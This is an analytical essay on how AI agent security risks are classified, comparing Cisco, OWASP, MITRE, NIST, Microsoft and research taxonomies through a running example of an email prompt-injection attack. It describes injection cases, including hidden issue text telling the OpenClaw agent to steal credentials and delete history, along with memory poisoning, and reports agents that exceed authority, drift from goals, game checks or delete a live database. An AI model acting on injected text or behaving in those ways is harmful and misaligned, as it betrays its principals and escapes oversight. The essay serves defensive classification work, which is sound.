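Cisco, which makes networking and security products, released the second version of its AI security taxonomy nine months after the first. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains two main changes, one of which reduced the number of top-level headings.

The first version of Cisco's taxonomy had separate headings for prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which someone gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Cisco found the distinction hard to apply. It says five researchers asked to classify the hardest attacks would probably disagree, and that the overlap made automatic detection less reliable. Cisco now puts both under "Goal Hijacking", with narrower entries that distinguish attacks by where the input comes from and how to defend against it. Cisco doesn't publish agreement rates from before and after the merger, which would show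 whether it worked.

The other change is a new top-level heading, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", with three techniques under it. Cisco uses "Excessive Agency" for an agent that acts beyond the authority it was given, "Goal Drift" for one that changes its objective on its own, and "Reward Hacking" for one that pursues the appearance of success, for instance by gaming the check on its work.

Cisco separates the two headings with a written rule because they need different defences. A case is Goal Hijacking if a user, attacker, tool or document introduces the new direction, and an autonomy failure if there is no identifiable outside instruction. The email attack is therefore Goal Hijacking, while the assistant leaking a rival's contract to get a better price is an autonomy failure, probably Excessive Agency. This distinction is almost the same as the one between a compromised agent and a rogue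 one.

The weak point is the word "identifiable". If the attacker's email has disappeared by the time anyone investigates, or the instruction came from a web page that has since changed, investigators would find an agent that seemed to change course on its own and would classify the attack as an accident. A company with poor logs would seem to have more rogue agents than one with good logs, even if both had suffered the same attacks.

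Cisco's taxonomy now has a prominent heading for agents, but it covers failures without an attacker. The taxonomy still groups attacks on agents with attacks on every other kind of language-model application. Cisco also gave the new heading the code OB-002, which used to mean "Jailbreak", so anyone comparing figures across versions will have to check which version each figure came from.

### The email attack in seven taxonomies

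| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Main entries relevant to agents | Where the email attack goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE 5.0 (AI entries as of 4.20) | Mistakes that make a product attackable | CWE-1427, for prompts; CWE-250, for unnecessary privileges | CWE-1427, perhaps with CWE-829; also CWE-250 if the assistant has more access than it needs |
| MITRE ATLAS (2026) | Attack techniques | LLM Prompt Injection; Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | LLM Prompt Injection |
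| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Attacks on machine learning | Direct and indirect prompt injection, as separate entries | Indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) | Risks of applications that use a model | Prompt Injection; Excessive Agency | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and possibly Excessive Agency |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) | Risks of agents | All ten | Agent Goal Hijack, with Tool Misuse |
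| Microsoft, version 2 (2026) | Ways that agent systems fail | All entries | Cross-domain prompt injection, Goal Hijacking or both |
| Cisco, version 2 (2026) | Attacks and failures, in one scheme | Goal Hijacking; Agentic Autonomy Failures | Goal Hijacking |

None of these taxonomies puts the attack under a heading like "vulnerable agents". All seven have a category for how the attacker gets control, whether they call it injection or hijacking. Most of them also classify other risks by mechanism, with separate entries for poisoned memory, malicious tools or unnecessary privileges. Exceptions include Sensitive Information Disclosure, which describes a harm, and Cascading Failures, which describes how a problem spreads.

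Microsoft's "agent compromise" comes closest to a single category for manipulated agents, and after a year of testing the team added a narrower entry beside it. OWASP's "Rogue Agents" describes the condition of an agent, but it is one of ten entries. No taxonomy in the table has a separate category for susceptible agents. Their flaws are listed under entries on prompts, privileges and supply chains, which makes sense if developers have to fix them one at a time.

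The taxonomies share some terms without agreeing on what they mean. "Excessive Agency," for example, has a different meaning in each of the three taxonomies that use it. OWASP defines it as a flaw that an agent can have before anything has gone wrong, including unnecessary tools and missing approvals. MITRE uses it more narrowly, as another name for unnecessary privileges. Cisco uses it to describe an agent's behavior. An assistant with far too much access that has never misused it would have Excessive Agency under OWASP's definition but not Cisco's. If an assistant has well-chosen permissions but ignores an order to stop, it could meet Cisco's definition but not OWASP's.

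Different sources can therefore classify the same event differently. When a coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025, Cisco classified it as Excessive Agency, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues list what appears to be the same case under Rogue Agents. Adding up "Excessive Agency" cases from several sources would mix flaws with actions.

The maintainers also did not choose their headings independently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name people from NIST, Cisco, Microsoft's red team and Zenity on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's agent list. They also say that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents, and Zenity contributed techniques to ATLAS. OWASP, Microsoft and Cisco all have an entry for hijacked goals, perhaps partly because the idea spread between colleagues.

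The documents show what their maintainers found useful, and the maintainers had different goals. Microsoft's testers benefit from a long list because each entry reminds them to try something. Cisco needed labels that people and software could apply consistently, so it merged two that they kept confusing. The CWE team wants to identify the mistake behind a vulnerability, which is often one that was already known. These are good reasons for each choice, but a category can be useful to testers without marking a real difference in how systems fail. No maintainer reports testing how people classify the same cases with and without a separate category for agents, so the documents can't establish that any of these divisions is the right one.

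Two of the taxonomies also contain something close to a facet. The first version of Cisco's taxonomy sorted threats under headings but also marked which ones applied to agents, so users could pick those out without a separate category. In version 5.0 of the CWE, MITRE added a field called "Dimensions", which records the aspects of a weakness that an entry focuses on, including the type of technology. MITRE could in principle use this field to mark the entries that concern agents. But both taxonomies' labels describe types of threat or weakness, not individual cases. CWE-250 applies to agents and to much other software, so marking that entry wouldn't show which vulnerabilities filed under it involved an agent. Whoever writes the record of each vulnerability would have to note that there.

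## What a good category must do, and how earlier ones fared

In the 1970s, the Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California collected more than 100 errors from six operating systems. The team began with ten categories and merged them into four. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) describes that project and presents a new scheme, which other researchers soon criticised. Much of the argument was about what a category must do to be worth having.

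### Six tests

Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, give six tests, which they take from a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso. The categories should be:

- mutually exclusive, so that a case in one category belongs in no other
- exhaustive, so that every case belongs somewhere
- unambiguous, so that the definitions leave no doubt about where a case goes
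- repeatable, so that different people classify the same case the same way
- accepted, meaning intuitive enough for other people to adopt
- useful, meaning that people learn something about the field by using them

Howard and Longstaff expect any taxonomy to fall short on some of these requirements, because it only approximates reality. They think simple lists of attacks do especially badly. Such lists often include both "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that lies dormant until a set moment), but a virus can contain a logic bomb. Real attackers also combine methods, so a single attack would belong in several places even if the methods didn't overlap.

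Most current lists for agents have overlapping categories. The email attack already fits two or three entries in OWASP's agent list. OWASP also accepts some overlap in its web list, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which calls it "basically impossible" to create ten categories without any. Overlap with injection is therefore a weak objection to a "vulnerable agents" category, because the existing headings would fail the same test.

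Howard and Longstaff's own solution is to stop looking for one label per attack. They describe an attack in five columns, in the order in which the attacker proceeds, and someone classifying it chooses an entry from each. The email attack would look something like this:

| Column | Entry for the email attack |
|---|---|
| Tool | Unclear; "information exchange" is perhaps the closest |
| Vulnerability | Design, for the model's confusion of instructions and data; configuration, if the assistant has too much access |
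| Action | Copy |
| Target | Data |
| Unauthorised result | Disclosure of information |

The last three columns are easy to fill in, even though the scheme dates from 1998. The tool column is harder. "User command" requires the attacker to enter commands directly, but here the attacker never uses the assistant. "Information exchange" includes social engineering, or talking people into giving things away, and the malicious email does much the same to a program. The column also has an entry called "autonomous agent", but in 1998 that meant a virus or a worm. This poor fit is some evidence that the attack is new, though adding one entry to the tool column would fix it.

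### One flaw, several correct labels

Biologists put two animals of the same species in the same groups. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) holds security taxonomies to that standard. It argues that the main ones fail because a flaw's class changes with the level of abstraction and the point of view from which people describe it.

The same flaw can have several correct descriptions. Suppose a program checks that a user is allowed to write to a file, then opens the file. An attacker who swaps in a different file between those two steps can get the program to write somewhere the user isn't allowed to. The programmer might call this a timing error, because the check came too early. Someone who maintains the operating system might say the problem is that one name could refer to two files. An administrator might say the program shouldn't have had permission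 to write to the second file.

The email attack is just as easy to describe in several ways. To the people who built the model's prompt, it is a validation error, which Landwehr and colleagues compare to a lazy gatekeeper who doesn't check a traveller's credentials. To the people who built the mail tool, it looks more like what they call an identification and authentication flaw, because the tool sent the contract without checking whose authority it was acting on. The IT department might see an assistant with unnecessary privileges.

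Whether that last description refers to a flaw depends on the setting, as with OWASP's Excessive Agency. Landwehr and colleagues make the same point about letting users install their own programs, which seems unsafe in an air traffic control system but normal on a personal computer.

People also disagree about how abstract a category should be. MITRE handles this by assigning each CWE entry a level. In MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, a "class" is very abstract, a "base" is more specific, and a "variant" is usually limited to one language or technology. Prompt injection is a kind of command injection, which is a kind of injection. Someone who calls the email attack "just injection" and someone who calls it a new weakness may therefore agree about what happened and disagree only about which level to use.

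"Vulnerable agent" adds the viewpoint of the principal, who sees the whole assistant as having failed. That is fair, but the term identifies the product without identifying the mistake, just as "vulnerable web server" does.

*Vulnerabilities Analysis* (Bishop, 1999) later proposed breaking vulnerabilities into small "primitive conditions" and preventing those conditions from holding. For the email assistant, the conditions might be that a stranger's text enters the prompt, that the model can wrongly treat it as an instruction, that the assistant can read the contracts, and that it can send them outside the company. People who disagree about the label could still agree on these conditions, and removing any one of them would stop the theft.

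### When to stop adding categories

Landwehr and colleagues think a taxonomy contains a theory of its subject, because whoever designs it must decide which differences to record. They classify each flaw by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where it is. Within each of these three groupings, they tried to include only categories that might help an analyst find flaws or a developer prevent them.

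One earlier taxonomy, for example, separates malicious flaws from accidental ones because the remedies differ. More code review and testing should reduce accidental flaws, but a company with malicious programmers may do better to hire more carefully. By this reasoning, agents would deserve their own category if developers had to protect them differently from other software.

Landwehr and colleagues also allow a category when there are enough cases. They admit that identification and authentication flaws could count as validation errors, but keep them separate because programmers had neglected these checks in "a sufficiently large number of cases". They don't say how many is sufficient. Five of the 50 flaws they document are in that category, and the category for timing and naming errors has only two. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a small number of reports, and this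 applies to their own categories too.

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann offer a more formal procedure in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (2013). They surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies, mostly in information systems and computer science, and couldn't identify the method used in 30 of them. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values, in which every object has exactly one value in each dimension.

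This definition rules out listing "injection" and "vulnerable agents" as values of the same dimension, since the email attack would have both. It allows one dimension for the type of flaw and another for whether an agent was involved. But Nickerson and colleagues also reject any characteristic that is the same for nearly all the objects. Recording whether an agent was involved would therefore be pointless in OWASP's agent list, where every entry involves one, but informative in a general vulnerability database.

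Their procedure starts with the purpose of the taxonomy and who will use it. The designer then proposes dimensions, tries them on real cases, revises them and repeats. Nickerson and colleagues suggest several conditions for stopping, including these:

- The designer has examined all the cases, or a representative sample.
- Every value has at least one real case.
- The last round added no dimensions or values, and merged or split none.

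If each published version counts as a round, Microsoft's and Cisco's taxonomies are unfinished, because both gained entries in 2026 and Cisco also merged two headings. The condition about real cases is a problem for forecasts such as Microsoft's first list of agent failures, because they could not include an attack until someone had observed it.

Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that a taxonomy is useful. The only general test of usefulness that Nickerson and colleagues can offer is whether other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) also found, in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, that researchers were applying Nickerson and colleagues' method inconsistently.

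### What happened to OWASP's web categories

Since use is the main test, it helps to look at categories that people have used for years. OWASP's web list is a good source of them because it has had eight editions, each limited to ten categories.

The closest precedent for agents is server-side request forgery (SSRF). Many web applications fetch a page or an image from an address that the user supplies. In SSRF, the attacker supplies an address inside the company's network, and the server, which is behind the firewall, fetches the contents. The server is a confused deputy, like the email assistant, because it can reach places the attacker can't.

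OWASP gave SSRF its own category in 2021. SSRF had come first in OWASP's survey of practitioners, although it turned up in only about 2.7% of the applications tested for it. According to OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), new categories like this one were likely to contain one weakness or a small cluster, and to be included "for attention and awareness". OWASP hoped to move SSRF into a larger category in a later edition, and in 2025 it made SSRF part of Broken Access Control. The only reason it gave was its general aim of focusing on root causes over symptoms.

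The change mattered less to people who label individual vulnerabilities, because they could keep using CWE-918, the CWE entry for SSRF, whatever OWASP did with its category. CWE-918 was the only weakness in the 2021 category. MITRE also made a CWE entry for the category itself, *OWASP Top Ten 2021 Category A10:2021*, but prohibits using it to label real vulnerabilities.

Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in other visitors' browsers, had been in the OWASP Top 10 since the first edition in 2003. OWASP moved it into Injection in 2021. The announcement, as quoted in The Record's *OWASP Top 10 ranking has a new leader after ten years*, doesn't explain the change. Rarity can't have been the reason, since Dark Reading's *OWASP Reshuffles Its Top 10 List, Adds New Categories* puts the flaw at about one in five disclosed vulnerabilities at the time.

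A more likely reason for the merger is that in both cross-site scripting and SQL injection, a program passes on an outsider's text and something else runs it as code. But OWASP describes cross-site scripting as frequent with low impact and SQL injection as infrequent with high impact, so the "Injection" heading is now little help to a developer deciding how much to worry.

PortSwigger, a web security company, reported that the 2021 draft also moved two narrower categories into broader ones. One covered flaws in how programs read XML files, and the other covered flaws in how they rebuild stored data. Broken Access Control came from an earlier merger of two categories, according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026).

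OWASP also renamed "Sensitive Data Exposure" to "Cryptographic Failures" in 2021 because the old name described a symptom. But its list for language-model applications ranks "Sensitive Information Disclosure" second, so OWASP evidently doesn't apply its preference for root causes in all its projects.

### Which categories lasted

OWASP added three categories in 2021. Two of them, Insecure Design and Software and Data Integrity Failures, were still there in 2025 (the second with "and" changed to "or"). Both cover many different mistakes, while the third, SSRF, was a single weakness that obviously belonged in a broader category. OWASP also kept "Vulnerable and Outdated Components" but broadened it into "Software Supply Chain Failures", which covers compromises anywhere in building and distributing software. The broadened category contains only five CWE entries and appears rarely in the test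 data, but practitioners overwhelmingly voted it a top concern.

Breadth therefore seems to help a category last more than frequency does. If so, a prompt injection category might be merged into Injection, since it covers a fairly specific attack and Injection is an obvious place for it. "Vulnerable agents" would be broad enough, but it would be an odd addition to the web list because none of the ten headings there is for a kind of product.

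OWASP has instead given some kinds of product their own lists, including mobile applications and APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. The mobile list had a new edition in 2024. The API list first appeared in 2019, and the security company Equixly (2025) was still relating the 2025 web list to the API list's 2023 edition. That edition has a separate entry for SSRF, so a flaw can have its own category in one OWASP list and be part of another category in a different list.

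The survival of these lists is fairly weak evidence, because a separate list can last as long as volunteers maintain it. A category in the web list has to compete for one of ten places, and in 2025 "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" took the tenth place, which had been SSRF's. OWASP has also already followed the precedent of separate lists by publishing one for agents, so the precedent doesn't show whether a general taxonomy should have an agent category too.

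There are only about half a dozen web precedents, all from OWASP, which often gave no specific reason for its decisions. Some of those decisions may have been about space, since OWASP caps each category at 40 CWE entries. Broken Access Control has already reached the cap, and Injection has 38. Adding several weaknesses involving agents to either category would require removing entries or changing the rule.

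OWASP's method offers a reason not to wait for complete data. The maintainers choose eight categories from test results and two from a survey of practitioners, because it can take years before anyone can test for a new weakness at scale. SSRF entered the list through the survey. An agent category could start the same way, with an announced intention to merge it later.

But merging a category for agents into a broader one might be harder. When OWASP gave SSRF a category, it could already tell developers what to do, such as allowing requests only to approved addresses. Developers who know the remedy lose little when a flaw moves under a broader heading. Prompt injection has no complete remedy yet, and the standard advice for its parent category doesn't apply well to email.

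## The arguments for a new category, for the existing ones and for a separate field

The lack of a complete remedy for prompt injection is also an argument for giving attacks on agents their own category. Other arguments concern credentials, memory and legal responsibility. Opponents reply that the problem is old, or that "agent" is the wrong kind of word for a category. A third group would rather record agents in a separate field.

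### A flaw that developers can't patch

In full, the argument from the missing remedy is:

1. Developers cure an injection flaw by making the system keep instructions and data apart.
2. Language models don't reliably keep them apart, so this cure isn't available for prompt injection.
3. Flaws that need different defences belong in different categories.
4. Attacks on agents therefore need a category separate from injection.

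The first half of David C's article supports the first two steps. The fixes for SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows (in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory) all keep instructions separate from data. Some ARM processors, for example, tag memory with its purpose, but a language model's prompt has no separate parts for instructions and data that could be tagged this way.

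He also gives a practical reason not to group prompt injection with SQL injection. Many web security specialists assume that the two work alike, which can lead them to rely on defences that fail against prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. He thinks prompt injection could lead to a similar series of breaches.

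But this argument is about models. His main example, the model that scores CVs, needs no tools, and the same flaw exists wherever a developer puts untrusted text in a prompt. The argument therefore supports a separate entry for prompt injection, which the CWE and OWASP's LLM list already have, rather than one for vulnerable agents.

An agent increases the damage that prompt injection can do. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can inject a prompt has direct access to every tool the model can use. The defence is to limit those tools with ordinary software rules, and existing categories for unnecessary privileges already cover a failure to do so. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

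### Valid credentials and the confused deputy

Access control checks whether an account is allowed to do something. A compromised agent uses the access its principal gave it, so it passes every check, and the principal suffers the harm. If no check failed, the label "access control failure" seems wrong, and supporters of a new category conclude that the existing categories don't describe what happened.

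*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A developer asks the open-source agent OpenClaw to summarise recent issues in a software project. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. OpenClaw runs with the developer's privileges, so its steps look legitimate in the logs, like those of the purchasing agent in the Australian guidance.

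Attacks that use valid permissions are much older than language models, though. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so staff had given it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission, even though the user didn't.

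Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct until staff gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution is a capability, which identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply one for it.

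The email assistant fits the same pattern. Opponents of a new category can therefore argue that attacks on agents don't need one, because the problem has had a name since 1988 and already has a CWE entry, CWE-441.

The second half of David C's article supports using the existing categories, since he compares the model to a confused deputy and links to CWE-441. But he also calls the model "inherently confusable", which partly supports the other side, because he thinks developers can mitigate a classical confused deputy but can't do the same for a language model.

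In Hardy's story, the compiler's code always distinguished its two jobs, writing statistics for the company and debugging output for the user. It lacked only a way to pass that distinction on to the operating system, and capabilities provided one. The email assistant's model can't reliably distinguish its principal's request to forward a contract from a stranger's, so an assistant with a capability for the contracts folder may use it for the wrong person. Willison and Bista's rule would withhold the capability while a stranger's email is in the prompt, but then the assistant couldn't answer a supplier's question about the supplier's own contract.

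So the existing confused deputy category, CWE-441, describes the attack well, but its standard remedy works only by making agents somewhat less useful. That might justify a narrower entry under CWE-441 for deputies that can't tell whose request they are carrying out, but it doesn't justify an entry for agents in general.

Social engineering is another precedent. An employee who forwards a contract because of a convincing email also uses valid credentials. No software update makes employees immune to deception, so companies limit what one employee can do and require a second signature for large payments. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest thinking of an agent as a "partially trusted human delegate", whose authority needs limits and whose errors the organisation must be able to recover from. If companies can handle deceived employees under existing headings, perhaps they can handle deceived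 agents that way too.

This comparison works well for lists of attack techniques, which already include phishing, but less well for lists of weaknesses, because an employee isn't a product. Somebody designed the assistant, chose its tools and perhaps sold it to thousands of companies, and an email that fools one copy may well fool the others. A weakness list should record any mistake the designer made.

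### Manipulation that lasts and spreads

An agent can save an attacker's instruction or pass it to another agent, so one manipulation can do harm weeks later, in systems the attacker never contacted. "Injection" describes only how the attack began, so supporters of a new category conclude that the label leaves out much of the danger.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that classifying an attack with several stages along a single dimension can hide its path. In their example, hostile text from an outside tool affects an agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and later causes an unauthorised action. They reviewed 66 studies and looked more closely at 22 that had tested attacks and released code, data or similar materials. Most of this evidence concerns prompts, memory and tools in single agents. Complex multi-agent systems received less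 attention, so there is less evidence that manipulation spreads between agents than that attackers can poison one agent's memory.

Attacks on ordinary software can last and spread too. In one form of cross-site scripting, a website stores the attacker's script and sends it to everyone who later opens the page. Worms have been spreading between computers since the 1980s. Neither led to a category for "vulnerable websites" or "vulnerable computers". Memory poisoning may well deserve its own entry, and OWASP's agent list has one, but that entry describes an attack mechanism rather than a type of vulnerable system. Determining whether real attacks on agents contain a stage that older attacks lack requires examining the vulnerability reports.

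### An owner and a reporting route

An attack on an agent can involve the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent and the company that uses it. Each can blame the others, and problems that nobody is responsible for tend to go unfixed. One argument for a named category is that it would make somebody responsible and give victims and developers a place to report attacks.

EU law provides a test of this argument because it now includes a reporting duty that doesn't depend on a category for agents. The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers hardware and software products on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents, to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification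 within 72 hours.

The reporting duty applies to products already in circulation, according to the law firm Freshfields. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that organisations supporting open-source software must report to the extent that they take part in developing a product, which could matter for open-source agents. The maximum penalty is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to Constantin's *The hardest AI security problems* (2026).

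A susceptibility that can't be patched probably still counts as a vulnerability under the Act. The definition covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and it doesn't require that a fix exist. An assistant that forwards contracts on instructions in a stranger's email has at least a susceptibility.

The manufacturer has to report a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The duty would apply if the manufacturer learned that a thief had used the attack to obtain a real contract, but not if a researcher had demonstrated it on her own assistant. The theft could also count as a severe incident, since that term includes events that damage a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential.

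The deadlines fit unpatchable flaws less well. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so if the manufacturer never finds one, the 14 days never start. Restricting the assistant's tools would presumably count as a mitigating measure. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification, whether or not a fix exists.

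The rest of the Act takes effect on 11 December 2027 and will raise a harder problem. Manufacturers will then be allowed to release only products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, based on an assessment of the risks. Prompt injection is well known, so a strict reading of this rule might keep most email assistants off the market.

The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* (2026) give a more lenient reading. A vulnerability is exploitable only if an attacker could use it under practical conditions, which depends partly on the access the attacker needs and the controls already in place. Manufacturers don't have to patch every vulnerability they discover later, and can sometimes publish a workaround or explain how to disable a feature instead. They may have to withdraw or recall a product if a very significant risk has no adequate remedy, but the Commission expects such cases to be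 exceptional.

On this reading, an assistant that can send mail only to colleagues would probably be acceptable. One that reads mail from anyone and can send any file anywhere would be harder to justify, because an attacker needs only the user's email address to attack it. Neither conclusion is certain. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law (*On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

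The Act also makes a product's manufacturer responsible for its security. According to CMS's *AI in every product* (2026), a law firm's analysis, a company that builds a model into its own product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer, regardless of who trained the model. CMS uses the example of indirect prompt injection, which it says typically arises in the integration, not within the model. The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* (2026) is consistent with this. It tells manufacturers to treat a ready-made cloud service in their product much like a third-party component and to protect the product against the resulting risks. A commercial model that an assistant reaches over the internet seems to be such a service.

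This weakens the argument that agents need a named category to have an owner. The law leaves gaps, but a new category wouldn't close them. Constantin notes that the Act governs products and not how companies deploy agents, so a company that builds an assistant only for its own staff probably doesn't have to report anything. The 24 hours also begin only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, which the Commission takes to mean being reasonably certain of it after an initial assessment. If the logs show only actions that look legitimate, the manufacturer may never become that certain.

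The news site Forkast argues that the Act's definition of a vulnerability doesn't suit agents. Its examples are an agent whose memory has been poisoned over weeks and one that has "hallucinated its way" to higher permissions. The first seems to fit the definition, because a memory that an attacker can poison is a susceptibility. The second is more persuasive, because a rogue agent has no malicious actor behind it, so its behaviour can't count as an actively exploited vulnerability. It might still be a severe incident, since manufacturers must state whether they suspect unlawful or malicious acts, which implies that some reportable incidents have other causes.

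A label for agents could still help people count cases. The 72-hour notification must describe the general nature of the vulnerability and the exploit, if available, but the Act doesn't require manufacturers to state whether an agent was involved.

### An agent is not a type of flaw

Each entry in a list of weaknesses should be a type of flaw, such as injection. An agent is an asset, something that an organisation has and an attacker might target, so adding "vulnerable agents" to the list would mix assets with flaws.

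Mixed units also distort counts. Suppose a database records 100 injection flaws in each of two years, and 40 of the second year's flaws are in agents. If the maintainers move those 40 to a new agent category, the number of recorded injection flaws falls by 40%, even though developers made the same mistake just as often.

Existing lists also mix assets with flaws. OWASP's "Vulnerable and Outdated Components", for example, named an asset. Some mixing is acceptable in a ranked list meant to draw attention to problems. It is a stronger objection to adding agents to the CWE, which developers use to look up the mistake behind a vulnerability. The objection hardly applies to a separate list for agents, such as OWASP's, because every entry concerns agents and the entries can still describe different flaws.

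Opponents also say that the category would overlap with injection, access control and supply chain risks. Some overlap is normal, but if every attack on an agent already fits an existing category, the new one would cover nothing extra. Chen and colleagues' taxonomy gives this objection some support. They consider the security of these agents fundamentally different from that of traditional software, yet several of their nine classes of failure have familiar names, including supply-chain compromise, privilege escalation and "tool misuse (confused deputy)". One incident can also belong to several classes, for example when a compromised plugin leads to prompt injection and then to privilege escalation.

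Even if the existing categories covered every attack on agents, that wouldn't settle whether those attacks need a separate one, because people can put an attack in a category that fits and still apply the wrong remedy. David C worries that people who think of prompt injection as another SQL injection will do this. Finding out whether it also happens with attacks on agents requires evidence about how people use the categories.

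The border between an agent and an application is also unclear. Baek and colleagues describe a progression from models that produce text, to agents that act, to larger systems with long-term memory and several agents. The CV scorer is an ordinary application if a recruiter reads its scores and decides what to do. If it also looks up candidates and emails rejections, it starts to resemble an agent. Chen and colleagues define an "open agentic system" by five properties: a model that plans, tools, memory, privileged execution and third-party extensions. But their table of such systems includes Aider, a coding tool that they mark as having neither memory nor third-party extensions.

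A written rule would help, such as counting a system as an agent if the model chooses which tool to use next. People would still disagree about some cases, and they would disagree just as much if a separate field recorded whether an agent was involved. But a mistake about the category removes the case from injection, where anyone studying injection could still find it if only the field were wrong.

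### Recording the answers separately

The argument for separate fields is that a record can then show how an attack gets in, what harm it does and what kind of product it affects. With a flat list, people have to pick the closest heading and record only the one of these it covers. Two recent projects use separate fields for agents, although neither was designed as a general security taxonomy.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of security tests for agents. Each test is described by its entry (how the risk reaches the agent) and its impact (the harm that results). The five entries are the user's instructions, untrusted outside content, compromised tools, contaminated memory, and failures that need no attacker. With seven impacts, such as leaked data and unauthorised payments, there are 35 possible combinations. Li and colleagues don't claim that all of these are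 equally common or feasible.

Critics of flat lists object that they mix entry routes with impacts. If "indirect injection" and "system damage" are headings in the same list, an injected instruction that deletes files belongs under both. Someone comparing failures under the two headings also can't tell whether the route or the type of harm explains differences between them.

Memory contamination and poisoned skills (add-ons that give an agent new abilities) can be either an entry or an impact in this scheme. If a stranger's email gets the assistant to save a malicious note, the entry is outside content and the impact is memory contamination. If that note makes the assistant leak a contract a week later, the entry is memory and the impact is leaked data. These two records describe a lasting attack better than the label "injection" does, but an incident database would have to link them to avoid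 counting one attack twice.

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces a model that monitors agents and diagnoses unsafe behaviour. It uses three dimensions: the source of the risk, the failure mode (what the agent does wrong) and the real-world harm. *AgentDoG* criticises earlier lists for putting prompt injection and unauthorised access at the same level, because prompt injection is a source of risk and unauthorised access is a result of it.

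| Question | Email attack in AgentCanary | Email attack in AgentDoG |
|---|---|---|
| How does the risk reach the agent? | Untrusted external content | Indirect prompt injection |
| What does the agent do wrong? | No separate field | Over-privileged action or improper tool use |
| What harm results? | Leaked data | Privacy and confidentiality harm |

AgentDoG has 8 sources, 11 failure modes and 10 harms. Someone who learns those 29 labels can describe 8 × 11 × 10 = 880 combinations, far more than a flat list could reasonably include. But separate dimensions don't make every choice clear. Forwarding the contract is both an over-privileged action, because the assistant shared sensitive data without confirmation, and improper tool use, because it used a legitimate tool in a way that breached confidentiality. The paper also classifies its own example inconsistently, treating unauthorised access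 as a harm in the introduction and as a form of agent behaviour in the next section.

Every extra field takes time to fill in and gives people another chance to disagree. If two people agree 90% of the time on each of three fields, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. Baek and colleagues avoid some forced choices by allowing several labels in each of their four fields, but a record might then list both memory and tools without showing which the attacker affected first.

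These drawbacks matter less to someone who needs only one field. A researcher studying how attackers get in would still have 90% agreement on that question, regardless of the agreement in the other two fields.

Several fields are also harder to communicate than a top-ten list, which a developer can read in a few minutes and a manager can use to plan training. But maintainers could keep the fields in their database and publish a short list based on it. OWASP already uses thousands of incident records to help rank its LLM risks, and adding a field to those records wouldn't lengthen the published list.

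A general database wouldn't need all of AgentDoG's labels. It could keep its existing categories and add a field for whether an agent was involved, which AgentDoG and AgentCanary lack because all their cases involve one. But a yes-or-no field would be too coarse. Chen and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a spying campaign against about thirty targets in 2025. Such a field would group this case with the stolen contract, although the agent was the attackers' tool in the first and their target in the second. A field for the agent's role could distinguish them, and a third value, for harm without an attacker, would identify rogue agents.

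## Experiments on whether agents fail differently from models and ordinary software

A company could try to predict how an AI agent will fail by testing its language model in a chat window and reviewing the rest of the system as ordinary software. If the combined results predicted the agent's failures well, the existing categories for model flaws and software flaws would probably be enough. Repeated failures that neither test had revealed would strengthen the case for a separate category.

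For example, malicious emails might fool a model 40% of the time, and an assistant's permissions might allow a quarter of the actions that attackers want. If being fooled and having permission are independent, about 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of attacks should succeed. A measured rate near 10% would suggest that the model's weaknesses and the permissions explain the agent's failures, while a rate of 20% would suggest that combining them causes additional failures, perhaps because the model is easier to fool when it has tools.

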